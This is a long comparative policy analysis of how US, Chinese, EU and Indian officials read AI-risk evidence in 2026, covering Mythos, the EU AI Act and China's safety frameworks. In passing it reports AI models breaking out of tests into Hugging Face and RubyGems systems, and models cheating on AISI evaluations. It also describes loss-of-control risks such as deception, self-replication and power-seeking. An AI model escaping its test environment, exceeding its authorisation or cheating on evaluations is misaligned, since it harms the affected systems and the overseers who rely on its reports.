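Trump first responded to the September call for a slowdown by pointing to America's lead over China, according to The News International's *Trump says ‘very negative forces’ are fueling growing concerns over AI* (2026). On 14 September he spoke of a "sick conspiracy" against AI, as CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026) reported. He also claimed that stronger regulation could let China overtake the United States.

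Trump's reply addressed the proposal more than the evidence. America's lead over China has no bearing on whether OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, and Trump did not specify which of the predicted "things" would never happen. His talk of negative forces and conspiracy, like Vance's earlier remark about dominant companies, concerned the motives of the people giving the warnings. But Vance's proposed test gives a mixed result here. Amodei was asking for restraint on his own company as well as others, which counts in favour of his sincerity, although a slowdown might also suit companies already in front. Trump had also consulted Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, ABC News reported. Nvidia profits when AI grows quickly, so self-interest is a reason to give Huang's advice less weight too.

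That same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States needed more open-source models to counter China's. Anyone can download and modify such a model, and its developer cannot take it back. Bessent was proposing to preserve the US lead by making models available to everyone, although in the spring and summer the administration had tried to preserve it by keeping a model away from foreigners. He was presumably not thinking of anything as dangerous as Mythos. Even so, the goal of keeping the lead does not determine whether officials should restrict a model or release it.

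### What strategic culture would predict

Writers on American strategic culture usually emphasise faith in technology, a belief that the country is safest when it is the strongest, and distrust of international constraints. If these attitudes shape official thinking about AI, officials are likely to expect technical problems to have technical solutions, worry most about falling behind, and resist foreign rules.

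The official texts match the first prediction fairly well. Vance and Kratsios both spoke of AI as a new industrial or human revolution, and the Action Plan proposes more research to deal with poorly understood models. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) attributed the American position in Paris partly to a "Whiggish optimism" about technology, a belief that history tends towards progress. It found this optimism across the English-speaking world, so the explanation should apply to Britain as well. Britain also declined to sign the Paris declaration, but it built AISI, whose tests supplied some of the most worrying findings of 2026. A government can evidently be optimistic about technology and still look hard for its dangers.

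Worry about falling behind appears in every text and also fits the restrictions on Mythos. USIP also traced the competitive stance through earlier administrations, which subsidized American chip factories and controlled chip exports to China. But a country in the lead has an interest in staying there whatever its culture, so this pattern is weak evidence for a cultural explanation.

The third prediction needs correcting, because the administration is comfortable with international rules when America writes them and other countries bear most of the burden. Kratsios rejected global governance, but the United States signed the New Delhi summit's declaration, as Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* noted. Vance called for international regimes that would foster AI. The Action Plan urges allies to adopt American export controls and proposes tariffs against those who undercut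 them.

Parts of the texts have little to do with national strategy. Vance complained about an image generator that drew George Washington as black, and the plan's deletions of references to diversity and climate change come from the same domestic political dispute. These are one party's concerns, and they determined which harms the government's risk guidance would cover.

### Disagreement within the United States

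American officials and politicians share a national culture and have many of the same findings, but they disagree about AI, which is an objection to describing a single American reading of the evidence. The Democrats' House leader had already called for a slowdown when Barack Obama urged the party to campaign on AI. The Action Plan threatens the funding of states with burdensome AI laws, which implies that some states want such laws. Within the federal government, the National Security Agency was using Mythos while the Pentagon was in dispute with the company that made it. Axios quoted one person who said that other agencies were seeking exceptions because they did not want to be bound by the Pentagon's "failed negotiation".

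Defenders of the concept can reply that strategic culture describes which arguments win and doesn't require everyone to agree. This is reasonable, but it could explain any outcome if scholars wait to see which argument wins and then call it cultural. They need to make predictions in advance, for example that safety measures will survive in Washington when supporters present them as protection against enemies, and fail when supporters present them as limits on American companies. Events since 2025 mostly fit this prediction. Testing for cyber and biological risks continued and the White House backed DNA screening, while the word "safety" was dropped from the institute's name.

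Even people who want more caution talk about the lead. When Anthropic answered the White House over Mythos, its spokesperson listed "America's lead in the AI race" among the priorities the company shared with the government. This is weak evidence of a common culture, because the administration had made very clear which argument it would listen to, and a sensible lobbyist from any country would have chosen the same words.

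## China: development, security and an equal say in the rules

Chinese leaders also worry about their place in the AI race, but they are trying to catch up rather than stay ahead. Their official doctrine is that a government must plan development and security together, because a country needs development to defend itself and stability to develop. AI safety is a small part of this planning, and officials judge any precaution partly by whether it would hold China back.

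### A very broad idea of security

Xi Jinping introduced what the Communist Party calls the "holistic approach" to national security in April 2014. The State Council, China's cabinet, set it out in a white paper, *China's National Security in the New Era* (2025). Its stated purpose is the people's safety and its foundation is political security, which means keeping the party's leadership and the socialist system intact. The white paper also covers food, energy, epidemics, separatism, supply chains and cyberspace, so a shortage of chips, a wave of online rumours and a biological weapon can all be matters of national security.

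In the Chinese text, the State Council admitted that China still depends on others for some core technologies. The official English version omits both this and an admission that the economic recovery was not yet secure. Whoever prepared the English probably wanted to hide weaknesses from foreign readers, so the Chinese sentence is likely a fairly candid sign of what worries the government.

Xi applied the doctrine to AI in April 2025, when the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, held its first study session on the subject since 2018. According to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he said that China must face up to the gap with others and master high-end chips and basic software. He also said that AI brings "unprecedented" risks and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese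 technology and policy, judged that he went further on safety than he had in 2018, and possibly further than in any earlier statement. Still, only one of the six paragraphs summarising his speech is mainly about risk.

Chinese officials worry about four main dangers from AI: China could fall behind, AI could unsettle society through hostile propaganda or lost jobs, foreign governments could cut off chips and software, and people could lose control of AI. Official texts have only recently begun to discuss loss of control at any length. Slowing AI development might reduce that risk, but it would make China more likely to fall behind and to stay dependent on others. An official who follows the doctrine will therefore count some of the harm from a slowdown as a loss of security.

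American officials view losing the lead in much the same way, so this part of the doctrine is not unique to China. The emphasis on social stability is more distinctive, but it doesn't always lead to caution about AI. In November 2025 Xi spoke to the Politburo about controlling online discussion. Georgetown University's translators, in their introduction to Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025), thought he saw AI as more of a help to that control than a threat to it.

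The State Council traced its security thinking back five thousand years and began the modern part of that history with the Opium War. But Xi's doctrine is barely more than a decade old, and Colin Gray thought a decade too short for a belief to count as culture. The fear of foreign coercion behind the doctrine is much older, which makes it a better candidate for strategic culture.

### What the official texts name

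Four texts contain most of what the Chinese government had published about AI risk by the end of 2025. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs published two diplomatic texts, the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) and the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), the second of which came out of a conference in Shanghai. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published two technical texts, the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) and version 2.0, which replaced it a year later. Jiang (2025) quoted version 2.0 at length in the China Daily article *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*.

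| Text | Weapons of mass destruction | Cyberattacks | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative, October 2023 | Not named, though it mentions misuse by terrorists and criminals | Not named | AI must always stay "under human control" |
| Framework 1.0, September 2024 | AI could greatly reduce the skill needed to make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | AI could find and exploit software flaws automatically | AI might copy itself, seek power and try to "seize control from humans" |
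| Action Plan, July 2025 | Not named | Not named | "Controllability" is a general aim |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Extremists could use AI to learn how to make such weapons | AI could contribute to cyber weapons | Sudden "leaps" in intelligence could lead AI to compete with humanity for control |

The diplomatic texts are mostly about fairness between countries. In the Initiative, the ministry said all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or social system. It opposed "exclusive groups", technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", and it supported discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern AI. Safety is the tenth of the Action Plan's thirteen points, after data, energy and digital infrastructure. Yet TC260 published its warnings about weapons and runaway AI seven weeks later. The ministry was addressing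 foreign governments, many of them in poorer countries that want access to AI, so its silence about catastrophes is weak evidence of how likely Beijing thinks they are.

TC260's first framework listed uncontrollable AI last among its risks, under ethics, just after AI's effects on traditional views of employment, fertility and education. American officials promote chip controls as protecting national security, but TC260 listed foreign export restrictions among the safety risks of AI systems themselves, because they could cut off chips, software and tools. The committee also described automatic discovery of software flaws 19 months before Anthropic announced Mythos, so Chinese experts had good reason to believe the announcement.

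Loss of control became more prominent in version 2.0. TC260 made preventing it a principle of governance, put human control first in a new appendix on trustworthy AI, and proposed circuit breakers for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, said the new principle guards against risks to human survival. But TC260 says only that sudden leaps "cannot be excluded", which is compatible with almost any probability above zero.

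Version 2.0 is not binding. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, counted nearly thirty risks in it and asked how the party ranks them. They wrote that control of politically sensitive content had driven most of China's binding AI rules. They also noted that TC260 had given the first authoritative Chinese account of the dangers of open models, including the risk that criminals could turn them into malicious models, but had proposed only better assessment of security flaws. Chinese companies release many of their best models openly, so a stronger remedy would have been expensive.

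Rules made since 2023 require companies to register any generative model that could influence public opinion and to pass a security assessment before release. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies must show, among other things, that the model upholds "core socialist values". It concludes that the current rules mainly address content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes. This may be because regulators have decades of experience in filtering content, while nobody yet has a reliable test for whether an AI system will escape control. The focus on content therefore doesn't prove that regulators think rumours are more dangerous than biological weapons.

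Zhang and colleagues also found a sign of greater concern in the national emergency plan of February 2025, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas for monitoring and prevention. They took this to mean that the authorities were seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. The list supports that reading, though a government can prepare for a disaster it thinks unlikely.

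### Mythos as a weapon and a monopoly

Chinese commentators mostly believed what Anthropic reported about Mythos in April 2026. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* collected the early reactions and found few writers loudly doubting the model's abilities, even though some people in China call Claude "anti-China AI". One anonymous security researcher said, exaggerating on purpose, that half of internet security workers should jump into a river. More soberly, the researcher said that people without skills could now attempt serious attacks, so it made sense to let large companies check their own systems first.

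A writer at Founder Park, a publication for entrepreneurs, saw a business plan and imagined Anthropic collecting "protection money" from companies whose values it approved of. Analysts in China for the consulting firm IDC worried that Chinese security companies would have to find and repair flaws without Anthropic's information, which would leave banks and power systems exposed for longer. All these critics assumed that the model works.

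*AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026) gave the political version of the argument. Li Yan works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank in Beijing. He accepted that the model could penetrate finance, energy, telecommunications and national defence, but his main concern was who controlled it. He called the few governments and companies with access an "exclusive AI club" and concluded that China needed its own technology that no foreigner could cut off. He also thought American permissiveness had let a few companies gain too much power, which gave China a chance to show that its system could govern AI better.

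Officials were apparently alarmed too. In August, The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* relayed a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that Chinese officials feared Mythos could be used as an offensive cyber weapon. According to the report, they also resented having no access even for ordinary use and were drafting possible sanctions on American AI companies in case Washington acted first. Their fear was reasonable, since America's National Security Agency already had the model and Chinese agencies could not use it to find their own weak points.

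This account is the most direct evidence of what officials thought of Mythos, but someone in Beijing may have wanted Washington to know how strongly officials felt. Xi was due in the United States on 24 September, and both governments were preparing for talks on AI. If the account is right, officials took the model's abilities seriously and thought an American attack plausible, but they could still have thought it very unlikely that an AI system would escape human control.

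### Blaming the companies

Two state-media articles of 9 August offered different explanations for the testing incidents. Xinhua raised company failure, publicity-seeking and a real increase in risk as possible causes. It quoted Andrew Soltan, an Oxford researcher, as saying that the breakout happened only because people had switched off the safeguards. It recalled that Sam Altman had accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" over Mythos. But it also reported AISI's conclusion that capable models working inside a company could cause harm by going beyond their instructions, without anyone misusing them. The article ended with Oliver Buckley of Loughborough University calling on developers to stop assuming that models will always obey.

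All three academics in the Xinhua article work at British universities, and the harshest accusation of hype came from the head of an American AI company. So people outside China are suspicious of these warnings too, although Xinhua's editors chose whom to quote.

The second article, *美国AI频频翻车，智能体自主攻击隐患浮上水面* (2026), appeared on the state portal China.com.cn. Its writer blamed the incidents on the race between American companies to push their models to the limit, and did not suggest that they were advertising. He cited another AISI evaluation in which all five American models cheated, in 7.8% to 14.1% of cases. He wrote that Chinese rules, by contrast, require AI agents to stay within what the user has authorised and to have circuit breakers. He also praised a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, for cutting the investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion from days to hours.

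The writer compared American test results with Chinese rules, but gave no results for Chinese models in the same tests. He also quoted AISI's explanation that the agents had acted as they did to complete the tasks people had given them. Nothing in that explanation is specific to American companies. If it is correct, the incidents should also raise an official's estimate of the risk from Chinese agents, except where Chinese safeguards have proved better in practice.

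### The case for refusing Amodei's terms

The Foreign Ministry's condemnation of "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" on 14 September was worded slightly differently in Chinese. In Xinhua's Chinese report, spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that spreading various "threat narratives" served nobody's interests. The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* (2026) reports that Chinese outlets had already accused Anthropic of peddling a "China AI threat narrative". Guo may have meant the same narrative, though the Chinese report's headline referred to narratives of an AI threat.

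Amodei's proposal gave Beijing a strong reason to object. Chen (2026) reported in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, written for the state-run Global Times, that Amodei wanted democratic countries to slow down only as far as they could while keeping the American lead. He also wanted to keep the chip controls. If the lead stays the same size, American companies can slow down only as much as their Chinese competitors do, and the chip controls would account for much of the Chinese slowdown. China would be safer from an AI disaster, but it would stay in second place for as long as the arrangement lasted. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told Chen that AI governance should not be a tool to "lock in" existing advantages.

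The United States and China could agree on how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be, yet disagree about a joint slowdown. Suppose, using invented numbers, that both governments put the chance of a disaster at 20% and count it as a loss of 100 units, and that a joint slowdown would halve the chance. The slowdown would then reduce each government's expected loss from a disaster by 10 units. The United States would keep its lead and lose only 3 units by slowing down, so it would accept. China would lose 15 units by giving up its chance of catching up, so it would refuse. If Washington dropped the chip controls and China's loss from slowing down fell to 8, both would accept, provided that the American loss stayed below 10.

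But the argument fails if the danger is large enough. At a 40% chance of disaster, the slowdown would save China 20 units, so China should accept even these unequal terms. A refusal would therefore imply that China put the chance below 30%, but only if its losses were those in the example. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows what losses it has in mind.

Beijing could also have proposed a slowdown on equal terms, but Guo's replies did not include one. Chen argued that naming a winner would not remove shared AI risks. That is a good answer to Trump, but the same argument applies equally to a country that wants to catch up before it slows down.

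Beijing wants an equal say in setting international AI standards, according to Lim's *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (2026). China has tried to win support for this by offering developing countries access to AI. A plan that its planning agency and other departments issued in July 2026 covered data, computing power and open-source development, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). These offers may win China votes and customers, but they do little to reduce the risk of losing control of a frontier model.

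### How close the speakers are to the leadership

Xi's Politburo remarks are the best public evidence of the leadership's view, because he was instructing his own officials. They show that he thinks AI risks are serious enough to need an emergency system, but he gave no probability and did not say which disasters he had in mind. Guo's job is to answer foreign journalists, so his statements are much better evidence of Beijing's diplomatic position than of its private estimate of the risk.

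The technical frameworks fall in between. Sheehan and Singer argued that version 2.0 was meant mainly for Chinese regulators and developers. The government released it during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the UN a week later, and the first version had already led to new standards. That makes it more likely that the warnings reflect real concern. But experts from research institutes, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei contributed to it, so it mostly shows what the leadership's advisers believe and what the internet regulator was willing to publish.

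State media are a weaker guide, since they reflect what the party wants people to hear. The Atlantic Council noted that Beijing benefits from presenting American AI governance as chaotic. An article blaming American companies for the testing incidents serves that purpose whether or not the leadership is worried about Chinese models.

Some leading Chinese scientists have been more direct than the government. In September 2024, Andrew Yao, Zhang Hongjiang and Xue Lan joined foreign experts in calling on governments to prepare for AI emergencies, as Zhang and colleagues recounted. Five months later the national emergency plan included AI, and two months after that Xi asked for an emergency response system. The scientists may have helped persuade officials, but the sequence alone doesn't prove it. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging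 AI Risks*, many of the academic debates about AI governance have had little influence on policy.

Chinese AI companies have reasons to please the government, so their promises are mostly evidence of what it wants to hear. Seventeen of them, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills but has not published the results. If it showed them to regulators, the government's private estimate of the risk may rest partly on evidence outsiders have not seen.

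## The European Union: rights, product law and dependence on foreign models

EU officials more often ask which legal duty a finding about AI risk triggers, while American and Chinese officials talk about the risk largely in terms of who is ahead. The EU's main instrument is the AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), which treats AI much as older EU laws treat toys, lifts and medical devices. A company that meets common requirements may sell its product in every member state. Under Article 1, the Act is meant to improve "the functioning of the internal market" and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights.

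Suppose researchers find that a program for sorting job applications ranks women below equally qualified men. An EU lawyer would first identify the product as recruitment software, then identify the interest it could harm as the right not to suffer discrimination. The Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses, so the seller has to manage that risk. The lawyer doesn't need to estimate how many women the program will harm, because legislators made a rough judgment about such uses when they wrote the list.

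*Charting the Geopolitics and European Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Csernatoni, 2024) counts four levels of risk in the Act. The table has two rows for high-risk systems because their deadlines differ, and it also includes the separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

| Class | Example | Main duty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Apps that undress people in photographs | Nobody may sell or use them | Since 2 December 2026 for this example |
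| High-risk, stand-alone | Software that analyses CVs, marks exams or assesses loans | Manage risks and assess conformity before sale | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk, inside products | A safety component in a lift or medical device | Much the same | From 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency | Chatbots and deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | Almost none | – |
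| General-purpose models with systemic risk | The most capable chatbots' underlying models | Test, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

### Systemic risk and the Code of Practice

General-purpose models don't fit the first five rows well, because one model can write poems, sort CVs and look for software flaws. The first draft of the Act did not cover them. Lawmakers added them after generative AI spread, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary.

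Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets out the duties for models with "systemic risk". Such a risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities, can spread widely, and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because many people use the models or because of actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, security, rights or society. This covers more than the "demonstrable" risks on which Howard Lutnick's American testing centre concentrates.

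The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how companies can meet these duties. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Yoshua Bengio also led the international scientific review, so the EU's list does not independently confirm that review's findings.

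The Code defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include deception, self-replication, power-seeking and models that build other models. Even a brief loss of control could count, because the Code, unlike the scientific review, does not require that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly.

Cyber offence means enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for instance by automatically finding software flaws. A model qualifies if it significantly lowers the barriers for attackers, so Mythos could qualify even if its wider effects prove as modest as some security professionals expected.

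According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a signatory has to identify each risk, estimate its likelihood and severity, decide whether it is acceptable, and add safeguards until it is. The company writes its own criteria for "acceptable" and has to justify them. Samwald and colleagues also invoked the precautionary principle. Where the data do not allow a complete assessment, companies should consider where research is heading, so they cannot treat missing evidence as proof of safety.

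### Why fixed duties help, and where they fall short

A large advantage of this approach is that OpenAI's duties stay the same even if one Commission president puts the chance of losing control of AI at 1% and the next puts it at 10%. The member states did not have to agree on a probability either. Companies can plan for the rules years ahead, and regulators can demand tests before a disaster makes the need obvious. In the United States, by contrast, a new commerce secretary can change what the government's testing centre looks for.

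Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

But someone still has to estimate the risk. The Act largely moves that job from governments to companies, and the Commission needs experts to check the companies' work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people when its enforcement powers began. Suppose a company has a turnover of €20 billion, so that its maximum fine is €600 million. If it sees a 10% chance that the Commission will catch it and impose that fine, its expected penalty is €60 million, and it has a financial reason to skip a precaution that costs €100 million. At a 50% chance, the expected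 penalty is €300 million, and complying would cost it less. The effect of the same duty therefore depends on how seriously officials enforce it, which may depend on how dangerous they think AI is.

### Technological sovereignty

European leaders also want "technological sovereignty", the ability to develop and run important technologies without relying on foreigners. In 2024, Csernatoni found little evidence that the EU could achieve this in AI. Private AI investment in the United States was $47.4 billion in 2022, while the EU had set aside €2.5 billion for AI in its Digital Europe programme for 2021–2027. Private and public money are not directly comparable, but the gap is very large.

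This goal often conflicts with strict regulation. A European company that spends money on compliance has less to spend on catching up, and if the Commission bans an American model, European users may have no good substitute. Building at home only partly reduces the dependence. The German Marshall Fund, a transatlantic think tank, reported in an April 2026 newsletter, *Mythos Cracks Digital Defenses*, that the French company Mistral had raised $830 million for a data centre near Paris, which will run on chips from the American company Nvidia.

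The conflict is probably weaker for the systemic-risk rules than for the high-risk ones, because most companies that build frontier models are foreign, while European banks, employers and manufacturers use or sell high-risk systems. A government that cared only about European competitiveness would therefore loosen the high-risk rules first.

### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

The EU loosened those rules in 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the first set of amendments to the Act, came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027. The rules for high-risk systems inside products now apply from August 2028. The Omnibus also removed machinery from the Act's direct requirements and left the Commission to write equivalent rules under machinery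 law. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI, but they must take measures to support that understanding, which is an easier requirement to meet.

The Omnibus also made the Act stricter in one respect, by banning AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It did not postpone the systemic-risk duties, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began on schedule, six days after the amendments took effect.

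The recitals of the European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), justify the changes by citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities, which would have made compliance more expensive than expected. The national authorities were certainly late. By March 2026 only eight member states had given the Commission their contact point, though the deadline was August 2025, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

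The other reason was competitiveness. When the Commission proposed the wider digital package in November 2025, its *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* estimated that businesses could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Reuters' *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027* (2025) described the proposal as partly an attempt to head off criticism from large technology companies, and quoted the Commission's defence that "simplification is not deregulation". In the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release on the final vote in June, Cyprus's deputy minister for European affairs called the law a step towards "a more competitive European Union".

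These officials argued that the rules would cost too much on the original date. None claimed that AI had turned out to be safer in hiring or lending, so the delay reveals little about their risk estimates. It does show that legislators can later change duties they fixed in advance. Parliament passed the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The new dates still stood in late November, when *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) described the Commission preparing for December 2027.

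### Mythos and the limits of market power

The best-documented European reactions to Mythos come from think tanks rather than the Commission. Two weeks after the announcement, Farrell (2026) wrote in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* that systemic risks had "unmistakably arrived". He works for Pour Demain, a think tank that wants stronger AI rules, so the conclusion probably suited his position. But his comparison with Britain is easy to check. AISI published its tests within six days, while the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the EU's AI rules, had been looking for a lead scientific adviser since late 2024.

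Farrell also pointed out that the Act requires a conformity assessment before a company sells AI for hiring or policing, but has nothing equivalent for a model like Mythos. He wanted public authorities to approve such models before release, as they do medicines. Under the Code, the company must finish its own risk assessment before release, but no official has to agree with it.

Even an approval rule would not have solved Europe's immediate problem. The Commission's strongest threat is to keep a model off the European market, which does little when the company is already withholding the model and Europeans are asking for it. European banks were exposed to the flaws that Mythos could find, but Americans decided who could use it. An official could conclude that Europe needs better testing, or that it needs its own models. Building its own models would add another developer to the race, and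 wanting them is a reason to keep rules light for European companies.

### Does the Act reach a model in testing?

The testing incidents raised a different legal problem. Yicai reported that Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, had complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

In September, when reporters asked about Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce safeguards. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) also quotes the Commission's view that the duties last from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission President promised the same week to bring AI companies together to discuss how public authorities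 could help them "pace" the frontier. She had already quoted a warning about human extinction from AI in her 2023 address.

Several lawyers doubt that the duties start so early. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market or into service. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research or prototyping before release, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out. On a literal reading, an unreleased model in a test is not yet legally a general-purpose model, so its developer has no incident to report under Article 55. For this reason, Küsters concluded in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably falls outside the reporting rules.

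The Commission can reasonably answer that Article 55 requires companies to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of these models as well as their sale, and that Recital 110, in the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions risks along the entire lifecycle. It would be strange to require companies to manage the risks of development but start the duty only once development is over. Farrell read the Act as covering pre-training when the company plans to sell the model in the EU. A critic can reply that a preamble cannot override an article, and that the duty could begin at release and then cover later development.

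A company may also use a model internally before selling it, for example to write its own code. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the Act applies once a company builds the model into a system and puts that system into service, even if only its own staff use it. On this view, the exemption for scientific research covers only models made and used solely for research. Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, makes a similar case. The argument is convincing for a model that employees rely on every day, but much less so for one that is only being tested for security.

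The testing exemption ends when a model goes on the market. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in the EU in July, the exemption would not cover it in the Hugging Face case, though it might still cover the stronger unreleased model that took part in the same break-in.

The Commission seems to be acting on its broad interpretation. Soares reported that it had acknowledged OpenAI's failure to file a required report on an earlier incident in May, when models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. It later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their incidents. But its powers to restrict, withdraw or recall models are of little use against unreleased ones. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company could say it had shut the model down and moved to another. He suggested that regulators might require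 limits on internet access until the company had fixed the problem.

The Commission also has a political reason to say its powers are sufficient. If it admitted a gap, it would face demands for new rules just after persuading legislators to simplify the old ones. A New York Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to regulate more, partly because of what it would cost if other countries did not follow. "Everything in place" therefore describes the Commission's legal powers and does not indicate how likely it thinks a disaster is.

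### Twenty-seven governments

The member states do not all want the same thing from Brussels. France and Germany backed the push to simplify the digital rules, according to Newswav's *France, Germany support simplification push for digital rules*, while progressive members of the European Parliament feared it would dismantle protections. Finland and Norway, which is outside the EU, led a proposal for an international body to monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries signed it and the EU supported it, Uuk reported. These positions are compatible, since a government can want both lighter rules for recruitment software and closer monitoring of frontier models.

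There is also disagreement within von der Leyen's own party. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and ally of hers, said enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like. Benifei thinks the Commission has the powers it needs but must give the AI Office more staff and political support. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, defends the Act by arguing that innovation depends on trust, which regulation builds. Michael Kratsios also considers public distrust a major obstacle to AI adoption but draws nearly the opposite conclusion about regulation.

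All this makes it hard to speak of one European strategic culture. The AI Act also exempts military and national-security uses, where such a culture would be easiest to see, and leaves them to the member states. The Commission's habit of treating AI as a product can be explained more simply by the EU's treaties, which give it strong powers over the internal market. Legislators used those powers to pass both the Act and the Omnibus. Officials would have had to write much of the law in terms of products and markets whether they were terrified of losing control of AI or worried only about unfair loan decisions. Researchers looking for strategic culture in Europe would learn more from national security agencies in Paris, Berlin or Helsinki, whose officials do not have to justify their views of a threat under market law.

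## India: development first, and access to the tools

India also depends on foreign AI models, but its officials have drawn a different lesson from this than EU officials have. They want AI to spread through the economy quickly and are wary of rules that might slow it down. The dangers they stress most are that India will miss the benefits of AI or have to rely on a few foreign suppliers for them. They put much less emphasis on disasters that nobody has yet seen.

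S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the IT ministry, explained this thinking in *Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan* (2025), an interview with the Washington think tank CSIS. He called AI "probably the one opportunity to leapfrog" and hoped it would help India become at least a middle-income country. A country with too few doctors, for example, could use diagnostic tools to get better results from the doctors it has. He also wanted India not to depend too heavily on "any one geography". He didn't mention biological weapons or loss of control, though the interviewer didn't ask about them.

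Krishnan was mostly describing the harm caused by caution, which for him includes patients going without a diagnosis while regulators deliberate. An Indian official could therefore reject a precaution that a European official would accept, even if both thought the disaster equally likely. No official document ranks the dangers in this order. The ranking is an inference from what officials stress, which is better evidence of their priorities than of their risk estimates.

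### Strategic autonomy and the memory of denial

Scholars of Indian foreign policy use the term "strategic autonomy" for India's aim of staying free to make its own decisions by not depending too heavily on any one power. *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary of the country's main AI policy document by the government's Press Information Bureau, lists strategic autonomy as one of the goals of AI policy. Prime Minister Narendra Modi made national sovereignty one of the five parts of his "MANAV" vision for AI, according to narendramodi.in's *PM Modi outlines the M.A.N.A.V. vision for AI* (2026).

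Other countries have restricted India's access to technology before, which could make this aim a lasting habit. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, supplier countries tightened their controls on nuclear exports. Controls on missile technology followed, and then sanctions on India after its 1998 nuclear tests. India began building its PARAM supercomputers in the late 1980s, after the United States restricted sales of American ones. PIB's summary lists a recent PARAM machine among India's AI achievements.

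There is little evidence, however, that this memory shapes AI policy. Krishnan didn't cite the old controls when he warned about dependence, and PIB didn't say why India had started building PARAM machines. Any importer that remembers the pandemic chip shortages might want several suppliers. By July 2026 officials also had a much more recent example, because Indian agencies had briefly used Anthropic's latest models before the American order of June cut them off. The link would be more convincing if officials had cited the nuclear controls in AI decisions, or had spent more on independence than India's present interests justify.

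India's investment policy seems open to American technology. Writing in The Wire before the New Delhi summit, the security researcher Ajey Lele counted $67.5 billion in commitments from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and warned that such investors might expect favourable data rules in return. These investments don't refute the cultural explanation, because strategic autonomy has never meant doing without foreigners. But if strategic autonomy is compatible with both building Indian models and hosting American data centres, it doesn't predict much.

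### The AI Governance Guidelines

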